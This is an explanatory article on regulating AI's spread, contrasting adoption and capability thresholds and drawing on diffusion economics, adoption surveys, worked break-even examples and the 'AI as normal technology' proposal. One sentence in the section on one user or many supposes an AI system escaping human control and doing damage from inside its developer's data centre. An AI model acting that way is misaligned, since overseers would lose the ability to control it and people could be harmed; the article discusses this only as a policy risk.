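# Regulating how AI spreads: adoption thresholds and capability thresholds

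## What it means to regulate the spread of AI

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) needs an event that triggers each rule. In much current policy, that event is a developer training a model that can do something new, or one so large that it probably can. A rival view is that rules should apply when people and firms start to use AI and to gain or lose by it. These events can be years apart, since a model may solve a hard problem long before a shop owner earns anything from it. A regulator therefore has to decide which event to watch.

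By September 2026, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, asked what percentage of Americans would care. He had just taken a few weeks off for his wedding, and in that time had used AI only for searches and a seating chart. He called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and expects its spread to take about fifty years.

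This is thin evidence, since it comes from one man's holiday in New England. The essay is more useful where Lambert complicates his own point. He thinks AI already is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity in knowledge work, which he puts at roughly half of the US economy. AI therefore begins to matter at different times for different workers, earlier for a programmer than for a plumber. Lambert fears a repeat of what historians call Engels' pause, the decades from 1790 to 1840 when British output per head grew fast and working-class wages stood still. He proposes no regulation, but others do. The view that policy should attend to adoption takes several forms and has no single author. Economists of technology supplied its concepts, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have built the best-known policy programme on it.

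### From invention to diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person or organisation to use such a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which the technology comes into regular use across people, firms and institutions. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, building the next language model is invention, putting it inside a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to take up the tool in large numbers is diffusion. The economist Bronwyn Hall (2003) uses "innovation" slightly differently, for the first public use of a new product or process, and notes that some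 of her colleagues call adoption itself innovation, because every adopter has to adapt the product or process to their own purposes.

Access to AI is not the same as its diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after OpenAI added slower "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come to a similar view. In *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*, Wright (2026) quotes him as saying that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize".

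The share of people who use a successful technology usually follows a stretched S over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near the top. In *Adoption of New Technology*, Hall and Khan describe diffusion as the result of many individual decisions, each often made by weighing an uncertain benefit against an uncertain cost. Such decisions are enough to produce the S shape. Suppose firm i would gain b_i from the technology, and the cost of adopting it, c, falls steadily. Each firm adopts once b_i exceeds c. If most firms have middling gains and only a few have very large or very small ones, a few firms with large gains adopt first, then the many with middling gains adopt in quick succession, and the few with small gains adopt last.

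Word of mouth produces the same curve. If people learn of a technology from one another, the share of eventual users who have it, F, grows at a rate proportional to F × (1 − F), which is greatest when half of them have it. In practice, firms also delay adoption after its expected benefits first exceed its costs. They cannot recover the cost of retraining staff and rearranging work, so they have reason to wait while the benefit is uncertain.

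Factory electrification is the standard example of a technology spreading slowly. According to BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery about two years later. Yet in 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Devine (1983) puts steam's share at around 80% at the turn of the century and electric motors' share at about 78% by 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory. Adoption was slow because factories were built around steam. A single huge engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the factory, and owners who only replaced the engine with a motor saved little. The large savings came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory floor.

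Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cite findings that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They doubt that the lag will be as long for AI, because software reaches customers almost at once over existing networks, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment. Electrification shows that the lag can be long, but we can't infer from it how long the lag will be for AI.

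### Two kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a regulatory threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity can be almost anything measurable. For example, US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties, and SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs.

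A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a rule or safety measure begins to apply. Developers can test for an ability directly, for example by checking whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Legislators have tended to rely on a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) fairly criticizes all these schemes for specifying what a developer must do as capability rises but barely addressing which downstream users may have access to it.

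The term "adoption threshold" can refer to two different points in the spread of AI. One is the break-even point, where using a system becomes worth the money, time, checking and compliance it requires of a person or firm. This point differs between users and moves whenever prices fall or models improve. The other is a set level of use, such as a number of customers or a share of the population. A legislature can set this level in law as a user threshold, above which legal duties begin, or a government can adopt it as a target, as China's has.

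The two senses can easily differ. A free chatbot can attract millions of users who get almost no benefit from it, while a bookkeeping tool may be well worth its price to thousands of shops that have never tried it. The level of use has the great advantage that regulators can count it. The break-even point is harder to observe, but it better explains why use grows.

Capability and adoption thresholds differ mainly in when they trigger regulation. Sarma and colleagues remark that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since they are predicting different events. A capability threshold applies early, when there is little evidence about real effects. Waiting for adoption allows regulators to use such evidence, but by then people may depend on the product and its makers may have the money to fight regulation.

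### Diffusion and proliferation

Diffusion is the spread of regular use, while proliferation is the spread of access to a capability, including to people who would misuse it. A capability can proliferate with hardly any use. If a developer publishes a model that can hack into power stations and forty people download it, the capability has proliferated but not diffused. AI can also diffuse without its most dangerous capabilities proliferating, as when a company serves a filtered chatbot to a billion people but keeps those capabilities to itself.

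Proliferation is so hard to stop, Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, because matching any fixed level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Regulators concerned with the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, can therefore concentrate on a few enormous projects, but those trying to keep a particular ability out of the wrong hands have more machines to watch every year. Toner proposes using the interval before a capability becomes widely available, which she calls the "adaptation buffer", to strengthen defences.

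The terminology is not settled. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "diffusion" for the spread of a capability, which Toner would call "proliferation". The US "AI diffusion" framework of January 2025 regulated chip exports, a different matter.

### How regulation changes the speed of adoption

Governments have a fair number of ways to slow adoption down, and some to hurry it along:

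- They can prohibit a product or suspend it, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023.
- They can issue permits by stage or by place, so that a company tests before it sells and operates in one city before it moves to the next. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, favour a version of this in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a supervised trial, and after a trial either releases the system or withdraws it. In their model a tax on expected harm does worse, because developers differ in how risky they believe their systems to be and the regulator cannot see those beliefs.
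- A cap on quantity limits the number of vehicles or customers, or how fast that number may grow.
- Duties that start at a given size leave small providers alone. They also give a provider just under the line some reason to stay there.
- Rules can put costs on the user. If a doctor must check and sign every AI-written note, each note takes longer and the break-even point moves further off.
- Liability makes a risky use dearer for whoever would have to pay. It can also speed adoption up, when buyers have been holding back because nobody knew who would pay.
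- Technical standards, training and public purchasing push the other way. They lower the cost of adopting or guarantee a first customer.

Economists disagree about how fast AI should be adopted, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how society learns about harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the risks over time. In its model, adoption should start slowly and speed up later, and if the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) assumes instead that regulators learn from real use. This generally favours faster adoption because it reveals problems sooner, especially if society can reverse the adoption.

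*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and as time passes. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. In each period the firm decides how far to scale it up, and it can never scale back down. The firm takes an outsized share of any gains, or bears too little of any harm, so its incentives favour speed. It may also know things the regulator does not.

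The policy with the strongest worst-case guarantee in this setting is a moving cap. The regulator works out the path society would choose given the regulator's information, lets the firm go anywhere up to that path without charge, forbids anything beyond it, and revises the cap as news comes in. A firm that stays under the cap is not a problem, because a firm biased towards speed holds back only when waiting for news is worth more to it than growing, and in that case society also gains from the wait.

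The proof assumes a regulator who can see how far the technology has scaled and can enforce the cap. It also assumes that scaling is irreversible, which is true in some cases but not others. A city can cancel a robotaxi permit overnight, but nobody can recall a model whose files are already on thousands of private computers. Koh and Sanguanmoo let "scale" stand for either development or deployment, so their result supports a speed limit but doesn't settle which of the two it should apply to.

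### One user or many

That choice depends largely on how many users a harm or benefit needs before it is big enough to matter, and for some harms one user is enough. Toner accepts that a single AI-aided attack on infrastructure, or with a novel pathogen, could kill thousands or even millions of people. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the labour market slowly, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* they note that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. For this kind of harm, the regulator has to monitor capability and access, and figures on average use are almost irrelevant.

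Other harms cannot occur until AI is widespread. Mass unemployment requires many employers to change how they work. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes two more. In a monoculture, one or a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw in them appears wherever they are used. In a cascading failure, AI agents in linked systems such as financial markets trigger failures in one another. A laboratory test of a single model will not predict either. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that safety and security measures should respond to capability, whereas labour and education policy can follow observed economic change, which leaves more time to adjust.

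Benefits also differ in how widely AI must be used to produce them. Hall and Khan hold that a new technology adds to economic growth only once people widely use it. Lambert, by contrast, imagines a patient whose family doctor prescribes a miracle cure that AI helped to discover. The patient benefits greatly from AI but may never have used it. Only one laboratory had to use the model, although the medicine itself still has to reach pharmacies.

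Many harms fall in between. A driverless car can kill someone even if it is the only one on the road, and the total number of deaths depends on how many miles such cars drive. Such harm doesn't begin at a particular level of use, so the regulator has to track both deaths per mile and the size of the fleet. The danger of people losing control of an AI system altogether is at the far end, and Toner explicitly excludes it from her case for adaptation. Such a system could do damage from inside the developer's data centre before it had any customers.

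## When AI pays for an ordinary firm or person

In the simplest model of diffusion, a firm adopts a technology once the benefit outweighs the money and effort required. With AI, the subscription is often the smallest part of this. A dentist who tries using a chatbot to write letters to patients also spends a few evenings learning what it is good at, reads every letter before sending it, and may have to ask a lawyer whether patient records can go into the chatbot.

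### The break-even rule

Suppose a person or firm would use an AI system n times in a year. Using it pays if

n × (B − K) > P + S + L + C

- B is the benefit of one use: the time it saves, valued at what that time is worth to the user, plus any gain in quality.
- K is the cost of checking one output, plus the average cost of the mistakes that get past the check.
- P is the price of the system for the year. If the supplier charges by use, the charge belongs with K.
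- S is the cost of setting the system up, such as connecting it to the firm's files or rearranging work around it.
- L is the cost of learning to use it well.
- C is the cost of complying with rules, where that cost does not depend on the number of uses. Legal advice and registration fees belong here, but a duty to review every output belongs in K.

Set-up and learning come mostly at the start, so the user has to decide how many years to spread them over. The break-even point is the number of uses at which the two sides are equal, n* = (P + S + L + C) / (B − K).

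A firm that uses the system ten thousand times a year can spread P, S, L and C over far more uses than a sole trader who uses it fifty times. Checking (K) recurs with every use, so a larger firm can't spread it in the same way. If K is as large as B, the system never pays, even for a large firm that gets it free.

### Computer vision in 2024

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied a rule of this kind to US businesses outside farming. Most earlier research had measured "exposure", meaning whether AI could in principle do part of a job. They studied whether using AI for that work would be worth the money to an employer. They chose computer vision, AI that interprets images, because its costs were better understood than those of chatbots.

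From a government database of occupations, they picked 414 tasks that consist of looking at something and judging it, such as spotting defects on an assembly line or reading a scan. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to reach that accuracy. Then they compared five years of system costs with five years of pay for the share of working time the task takes up. If the system was cheaper, they counted the task as worth automating. Because the system in this comparison is exactly as accurate as the worker, B is simply the pay saved, and there is no extra checking to count. Whether a task is worth automating therefore depends almost entirely on the cost of building and maintaining the system.

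The study's example is a small bakery with five bakers, who earn $48,000 a year each. Checking ingredients by eye makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera system that did it would save 5 × $48,000 × 6%, or about $14,000 a year. The study estimates that the engineering for a typical system costs $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year in maintenance. Even a bare-bones version, with free data, free computing and a small team, costs $165,000 plus $122,840 a year, so maintenance alone is more than eight times the saving. With the study's five-year lifespan and 5% discount rate, a bakery would need about 55 bakers for the bare-bones system to pay for itself. The typical system would require about 220, not counting the cost of data and computing.

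Across the economy, 36% of jobs included at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% included one that was worth automating. Vision tasks made up 1.6% of all compensation, and 23% of that was worth automating. Cheaper engineering or data, or a lower standard of accuracy, raised this share to 33% at most. It rose to 30% if a system was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced. Even under the bare-bones assumptions, the share was only 49%, because many vision tasks are small parts of jobs in small firms. Each additional group of tasks became worth automating only after another large proportional cut in costs.

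Sharing a system among firms made far more difference. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system did each task for the whole economy, the share worth automating rose to 88%. A supplier could move towards this by building a system once and renting it out. The paper gives reasons to doubt that this would happen quickly: a system trained to find broken bones may be no use for tumours, firms guard their data, and each customer takes effort to win. In the paper's simulations, shared systems whose reach grew by 20% a year brought substantial automation within a decade, whereas growth of 5% a year took several decades. The pace also depended on how fast system costs fell. If they halved every year, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026, but if they fell by 10% a year, less than half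 would be by 2042.

The 23% figure is a rough estimate. The engineering costs for all 414 tasks come from one case study of a project that didn't involve images. The data behind the cost formula stop at 95% accuracy, but about 40% of the tasks require higher accuracy. The study also counts only systems that replace a worker at a task, so it leaves out the more common case in which AI helps someone do it.

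### What cheaper models changed

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that firms would usually have to pay to adapt a model to their needs. They thought general-purpose models were unlikely to change this, partly because they expected progress to slow. But progress has not slowed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports steady improvement in cost and ability, which is accelerating by some measures. It cites an estimate that better algorithms triple models' efficiency every year. If the whole cost of a system fell that fast, it would fall faster than in any of the 2024 simulations.

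But the total cost doesn't fall that fast. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, two members of the 2024 team point out that if data or staff get cheaper more slowly than computing, they become the bottleneck. Most of the bakery's bill went on engineers, and computing was only a small part of it.

Renting AI has changed the bill more. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025. Among firms with fewer than 500 employees, median expected spending on AI in 2026 was $12,500 per firm and $357 per employee. For larger firms the medians were $300,000 and $258. Most of the money went on subscriptions, services and training. In the 2024 study a bakery and a car maker faced the same engineering bill, but they now pay roughly in proportion to their size. At $357 per employee,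 the five-person bakery would pay about $1,800 a year. That is far less than $1,765,000, but it would not buy a working flour-inspection system, because someone would still have to mount the camera and deal with false alarms.

Later research also suggests that firms are less likely to aim for full automation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a follow-up involving Thompson from the original team, estimates that single firms could profitably automate work accounting for about 11% of vision-related pay. That figure covers only the part of each task that depends on sight. The paper also concludes that partial automation is often the rational choice, even in the long run. The last few points of accuracy cost the most, so a firm may do better to let the system handle routine cases and keep a person for the rest.

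Both changes make regulation matter more to the decision. Few rules could have added enough to the cost of a system priced at over a million dollars to change a baker's decision. If the system instead costs $20 a month and a person stays to supervise it, a few minutes of required paperwork can cost more than the software.

### A surveyor and her chatbot

In an invented example, a self-employed surveyor inspects houses for buyers and values her time at $60 an hour. A chatbot turns her notes into a draft report, which saves her 25 minutes of typing, but she spends 15 minutes checking the draft. She therefore saves 10 minutes, worth $10, on each report. The subscription is $20 a month. Set-up and learning take her 12 hours, worth $720, and she wants to earn that back within a year, which adds $60 a month. Her fixed costs are therefore $80 a month, and she breaks even at eight reports a month.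 She writes twelve, so she gains $40 a month.

Now suppose the law requires her to compare every statement in an AI-drafted report with her photographs and sign a record that she has done so, which takes five minutes per report. Her gain per report halves to $5, and the break-even point doubles to sixteen reports a month. At twelve reports she would lose $20 a month, so she goes back to typing. If the review took ten minutes, she would gain nothing per report and could not break even at any volume.

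| Case | Gain per report | Fixed cost per month | Break-even reports per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, first year | $10 | $80 | 8 |
| Five-minute review, first year | $5 | $80 | 16 |
| Ten-minute review, first year | $0 | $80 | none |
| Five-minute review, after first year | $5 | $20 | 4 |
| Trusted tool, first year | $15 | $90 | 6 |

A review requirement deters small firms more than large ones, and newcomers more than existing users. A firm that writes 200 reports a month would keep the chatbot under the five-minute review, even if its fixed costs were ten times the surveyor's. After a year, the surveyor has earned back her set-up and learning costs, and only the subscription remains. If the rule takes effect then, she breaks even at four reports and keeps using the chatbot.

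The rule may still be a good one, because the formula includes the surveyor's costs but not the buyer's. Suppose the review catches one missed structural crack in every thousand reports, and a missed crack costs the buyer $20,000. The review is then worth $20 a report to buyers and costs the surveyor $5. But if it leads her to give up the chatbot and type the reports herself, whether buyers are better off depends on how many cracks she misses unaided.

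A rule can also lower the break-even point. The surveyor does much of her checking because she doesn't know how often the chatbot invents a measurement, or who pays when it does. Suppose a standard requires the supplier to test the system on real surveys and accept liability for invented figures. If the supplier adds $10 to the monthly price and she can safely cut her checking from 15 minutes to ten, she breaks even at six reports. Some clients who had refused AI-drafted reports might also accept them, which would raise n. This works only if the standard makes the system more reliable or shifts the loss to somebody else. A certificate that merely made her less careful would reduce her checking time but raise the cost of mistakes.

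The obstacles businesses report fit this picture. Among the firms in Baslandze and colleagues' survey that had not invested in AI, the top reasons were immature technology, untrained staff, privacy concerns and uncertainty about what AI can do. Regulation itself isn't on that list, though some of the privacy concerns may be about privacy law. Brown (2026), in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, reports that the investor Marc Andreessen warned a Federal Reserve conference that regulation could limit AI's economic impact. Training would lower L, and credible testing or clear rules on data could address much of what else holds these firms back.

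### How many people and firms use AI

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gives estimates of American AI adoption for the end of 2025 that range from 18% to 78%. In a Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used AI. About 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. The 78% figure, from a survey of executives, estimates the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI in any form.

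Allen attributes most of the variation between surveys to what each one counts. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees account for 56% of jobs. A survey that weights all firms equally therefore mostly reflects tiny businesses, while one that weights them by employment mostly reflects big companies, which use AI more.

Weighting can't explain the whole gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the Census survey by employment and gets only 32%. Much of the remaining gap between 32% and 78% probably comes from differences in what the surveys ask and who answers them. Allen notes that Census respondents may think the survey is asking about substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report that they are using AI.

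The wording of a survey question can by itself greatly change measured AI use. In October 2025, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), 10% of respondents told the Census Bureau that they used AI in "the production of goods and services". The following month the bureau started asking about "any business function", and by the end of the year the figure was 18%. Any law or target that relies on a level of use would face the same difficulty, since the definition can affect the figure as much as the technology does.

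Growth since then has been modest. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms used AI in the period to 3 May 2026. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. Use rose over the preceding months among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. About 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14% in retail. TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives a figure of just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

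In a survey of executives described by Allwork.Space, 71% of British firms and 78% of American firms use at least one form of AI. The American figure matches the one that Allen describes as weighted by employment. The British figure is probably weighted the same way, so it reflects large employers more than the typical British firm, which is small. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports that 45% of large firms in the European Union had deployed AI, compared with 24% of small ones.

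### How deeply they use it

In November 2026, economists told Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh that use of AI was "wide but shallow" and that firms, not the technology, were setting the pace of adoption (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026). Several groups of researchers had reached a similar view, though they mean different things by "shallow".

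Baslandze and colleagues found that many firms pay for AI but few spend much on it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, found generative AI in use across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers used it. This is a problem for any forecast that assigns one break-even point to a whole occupation, because people doing nearly the same work make different decisions. Perhaps their hours differ in value, some have already learned to use AI, or some have not yet noticed that it would be worth using.

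Allen reports that only 12% of American workers used generative AI for work every day in the week before the November 2025 survey. Executives most often described their own use as up to an hour a week.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) estimates the gap between what AI tools can do and how most people use them, which it calls the "capability overhang". It measures how deeply people use AI by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while it works on a problem and before it answers. To compare people on the same plan, it looked only at ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. Subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, the leading ones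 used three times as many per person as the lagging ones.

These figures show that use is very uneven, but they do not measure the overhang as OpenAI defines it. They compare users with one another, not with the limit of what the model can do. OpenAI concedes that the measure is an imperfect proxy for this reason, but argues that the true gap is larger because the figures leave out its most advanced subscribers. The figures also leave out everyone who doesn't subscribe. Tokens also measure effort rather than value. A student who asks for fifty difficult proofs for fun uses more tokens than a widow who asks one simple question about her pension, but the widow may gain more. Many products have a few heavy users and many light ones, and the light users aren't necessarily missing anything.

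OpenAI makes money from deeper use of ChatGPT, and the report goes on to offer governments the company's own programmes for schools, health services, skills training and start-ups as a remedy. That is a reason to be careful with the word "overhang", which implies that the median subscriber ought to be using more, but not to doubt the counts. Other figures in the report are harder to explain as light use by satisfied customers. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, whose employers pay for it, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

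The break-even rule separates two explanations for light use. Some people would gain from using AI more but have not put in the effort to learn how, and training would help them. For others, the benefit of additional use would not justify the time spent on prompting and checking, so training would waste their time. Token counts are the same for both groups. Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics disagree about a related question, whether slow adoption mainly reflects the limits of the models.

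Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise records through March 2026 and found that use grew rapidly, both because new customers joined and because existing ones used it more. Organisations differed widely in how fast and how broadly they adopted it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reports that adoption among America's largest listed companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. Technology companies adopted AI very quickly, and the others more slowly but at an increasing pace.

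### What the use has produced so far

AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, attribute the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects later. In the survey that Allwork.Space describes, 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

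Studies of individual firms find larger gains. European research by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, reported by Slashdot, found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, with most of the gains going to medium and large firms. Because productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI in the first place, the researchers matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption to predict the European firm's. This helps only if whatever led the American firms to adopt AI had no other connection with productivity in Europe. A software boom on both continents, for example, could increase both American adoption and European productivity.

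Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity gains from the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI. The gains were about 0.6% in 2025, and the expected gains for 2026 were 1.6% for smaller firms and 2.4% for larger ones. The executives' direct estimates of the productivity gain were higher. Baslandze and colleagues think this is probably because some revenue hasn't arrived yet and some quality improvements don't show up in revenue. The difference could also reflect optimism, since executives who have bought a system have a motive to believe it works.

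Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* describes a study of 25,000 workers in white-collar jobs where AI ought to help, such as accounting and software development. AI users saved only 3% of their time on average. OpenAI's report features a Dutch family doctor who saves an estimated third of her time by having a chatbot draft replies to patients, which she then reviews and personalises. Both can be true, since a company choosing a success story will naturally choose someone far above the average.

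A rough calculation shows why the national figures barely move. If 41% of workers use AI and each saves 3% of their time, the saving is about 1.2% of all working time, which raises output only if people use that time productively. These figures come from different surveys, and models have improved since, so the result is only a guide to scale. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds that profitability dips and then rises (a "J-curve") among companies that have built AI deeply into their operations, with little effect on productivity so far.

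### Who the average person is

Lambert asked when average people will feel AI's impact, and the answer depends on whether "average" means the mean or the median. Suppose AI is worth $100 a year to each of nine people and $9,100 to a tenth person. The mean gain is $1,000 and the median is $100. National income per head is a mean, so it would show a healthy gain long before the median person noticed much. By Allen's figures, the median American worker did not use generative AI for work in November 2025. About half the population used it outside work, so the median person there was on the border between using it and not using it.

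The choice of unit matters even more for firms. The median American firm has fewer than five employees, but according to Svanberg and colleagues, the median employee works at a firm with 500 to 749. "The average firm" in a policy could refer to either size, and the two have very different break-even points.

A worker who uses AI may also keep little of the gain. In the study that Workplace Insight describes, only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached them as higher pay. An employee who finishes early may just get more work, so AI can benefit the employer but not the person using it. It can also benefit only the employee, if she quietly takes the saved time as leisure. A self-employed surveyor keeps whatever she saves, at least until her competitors adopt the same tool and cut their fees.

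Warsh has asked whether the benefits will go to workers, to consumers through lower prices, or to the owners of capital. EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026) reports that his task force has not settled this. One person can be in all three groups. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) said that the workers most exposed to replacement by AI are not the ones who gain from its help. Central Banking's report mentions a possible "China shock" for white-collar workers, a term that refers to the surge of Chinese imports that made goods cheaper for American shoppers while many factory towns lost work.

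The numbers in this next example are also invented. A translator uses a free chatbot to understand medical letters and dispute a bill, which is worth $300 a year to her. AI also lowers the prices of other things she buys, saving her $600. But it lets her clients translate routine documents themselves, which cuts her income by $4,500. She earns back $1,000 of that by using AI in her own work. Overall, she is $2,600 a year worse off than if nobody had AI.

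She will still use AI. The break-even rule compares using AI with not using it, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Her clients have chatbots whatever she does, so giving up her own would cost her another $1,300, including the $300 it saves her at home. Adoption surveys would correctly count her as a user for whom AI pays, both at home and at work. A government would have to look at her income to find out that the spread of AI has left her worse off.

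## The proposal to treat AI as a normal technology

The translator loses income because her clients use AI, and she would have lost nothing if the same models had stayed in a laboratory. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor build a theory of AI policy on cases like hers. They call AI "normal" because they think people can and should keep control of it as a tool, and that its effects will arrive gradually, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. Normal technologies can still be major ones, since they count electricity and the internet among them. They argue against people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and want policy to centre on controlling it.

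### From methods to effects

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the steps from invention to diffusion as a causal chain that ends when organisations and laws have adapted to the technology. They hold that benefits and risks both arise mainly at deployment rather than during development. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example of each step, a way to measure it and some things that slow it down.

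| Step | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and the last stretch of work to fit a real setting |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

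Progress at one step doesn't reliably predict progress at the next. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. The legal tasks that are easiest to score, such as sorting requests by area of law, would change the profession least if AI took them over. AI would change it far more by preparing court filings, which are harder to score because they have no single right answer.

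AI spreads most slowly in safety-critical uses because developers have to learn from real use, where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop: the system performs, and its makers use the resulting data to improve it. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies could only make each round of road tests a little larger than the last. Existing safety rules and the caution of professionals slow such uses further. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors used AI, though often for jobs like transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023.

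### What governments should do

Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to focus on the use of AI rather than its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers. They want regulation to differ by sector, as it does for cars and aircraft. Their proposal gives legislatures no adoption threshold to copy into law, such as a number of users or a level of use at which duties begin. But they call the adoption rate of new applications "a key metric to track", and they accept that very fast adoption could leave regulators too little time to act. As of April 2025, they had seen no such case in a consequential task.

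"AI as Normal Technology" makes gathering evidence the first priority. It recommends that governments fund research on how attackers use AI, about which little is known, and monitor how people use AI and how it fails. It also recommends that governments tell researchers what evidence would change policy and, when weighing a policy, count the evidence it would produce as a benefit.

The second is resilience, the capacity to limit harm when it comes. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures by whether they would still help if AI turned out not to be normal:

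- Some would help in any case. These include support for a free press and fair labour markets, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- Others would help with a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging competition through openly released models and dividing authority among several regulators. Governments should pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

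They reject nonproliferation, which includes licences to build or distribute powerful models and bans on publishing them, and would rather strengthen defences against misuse.

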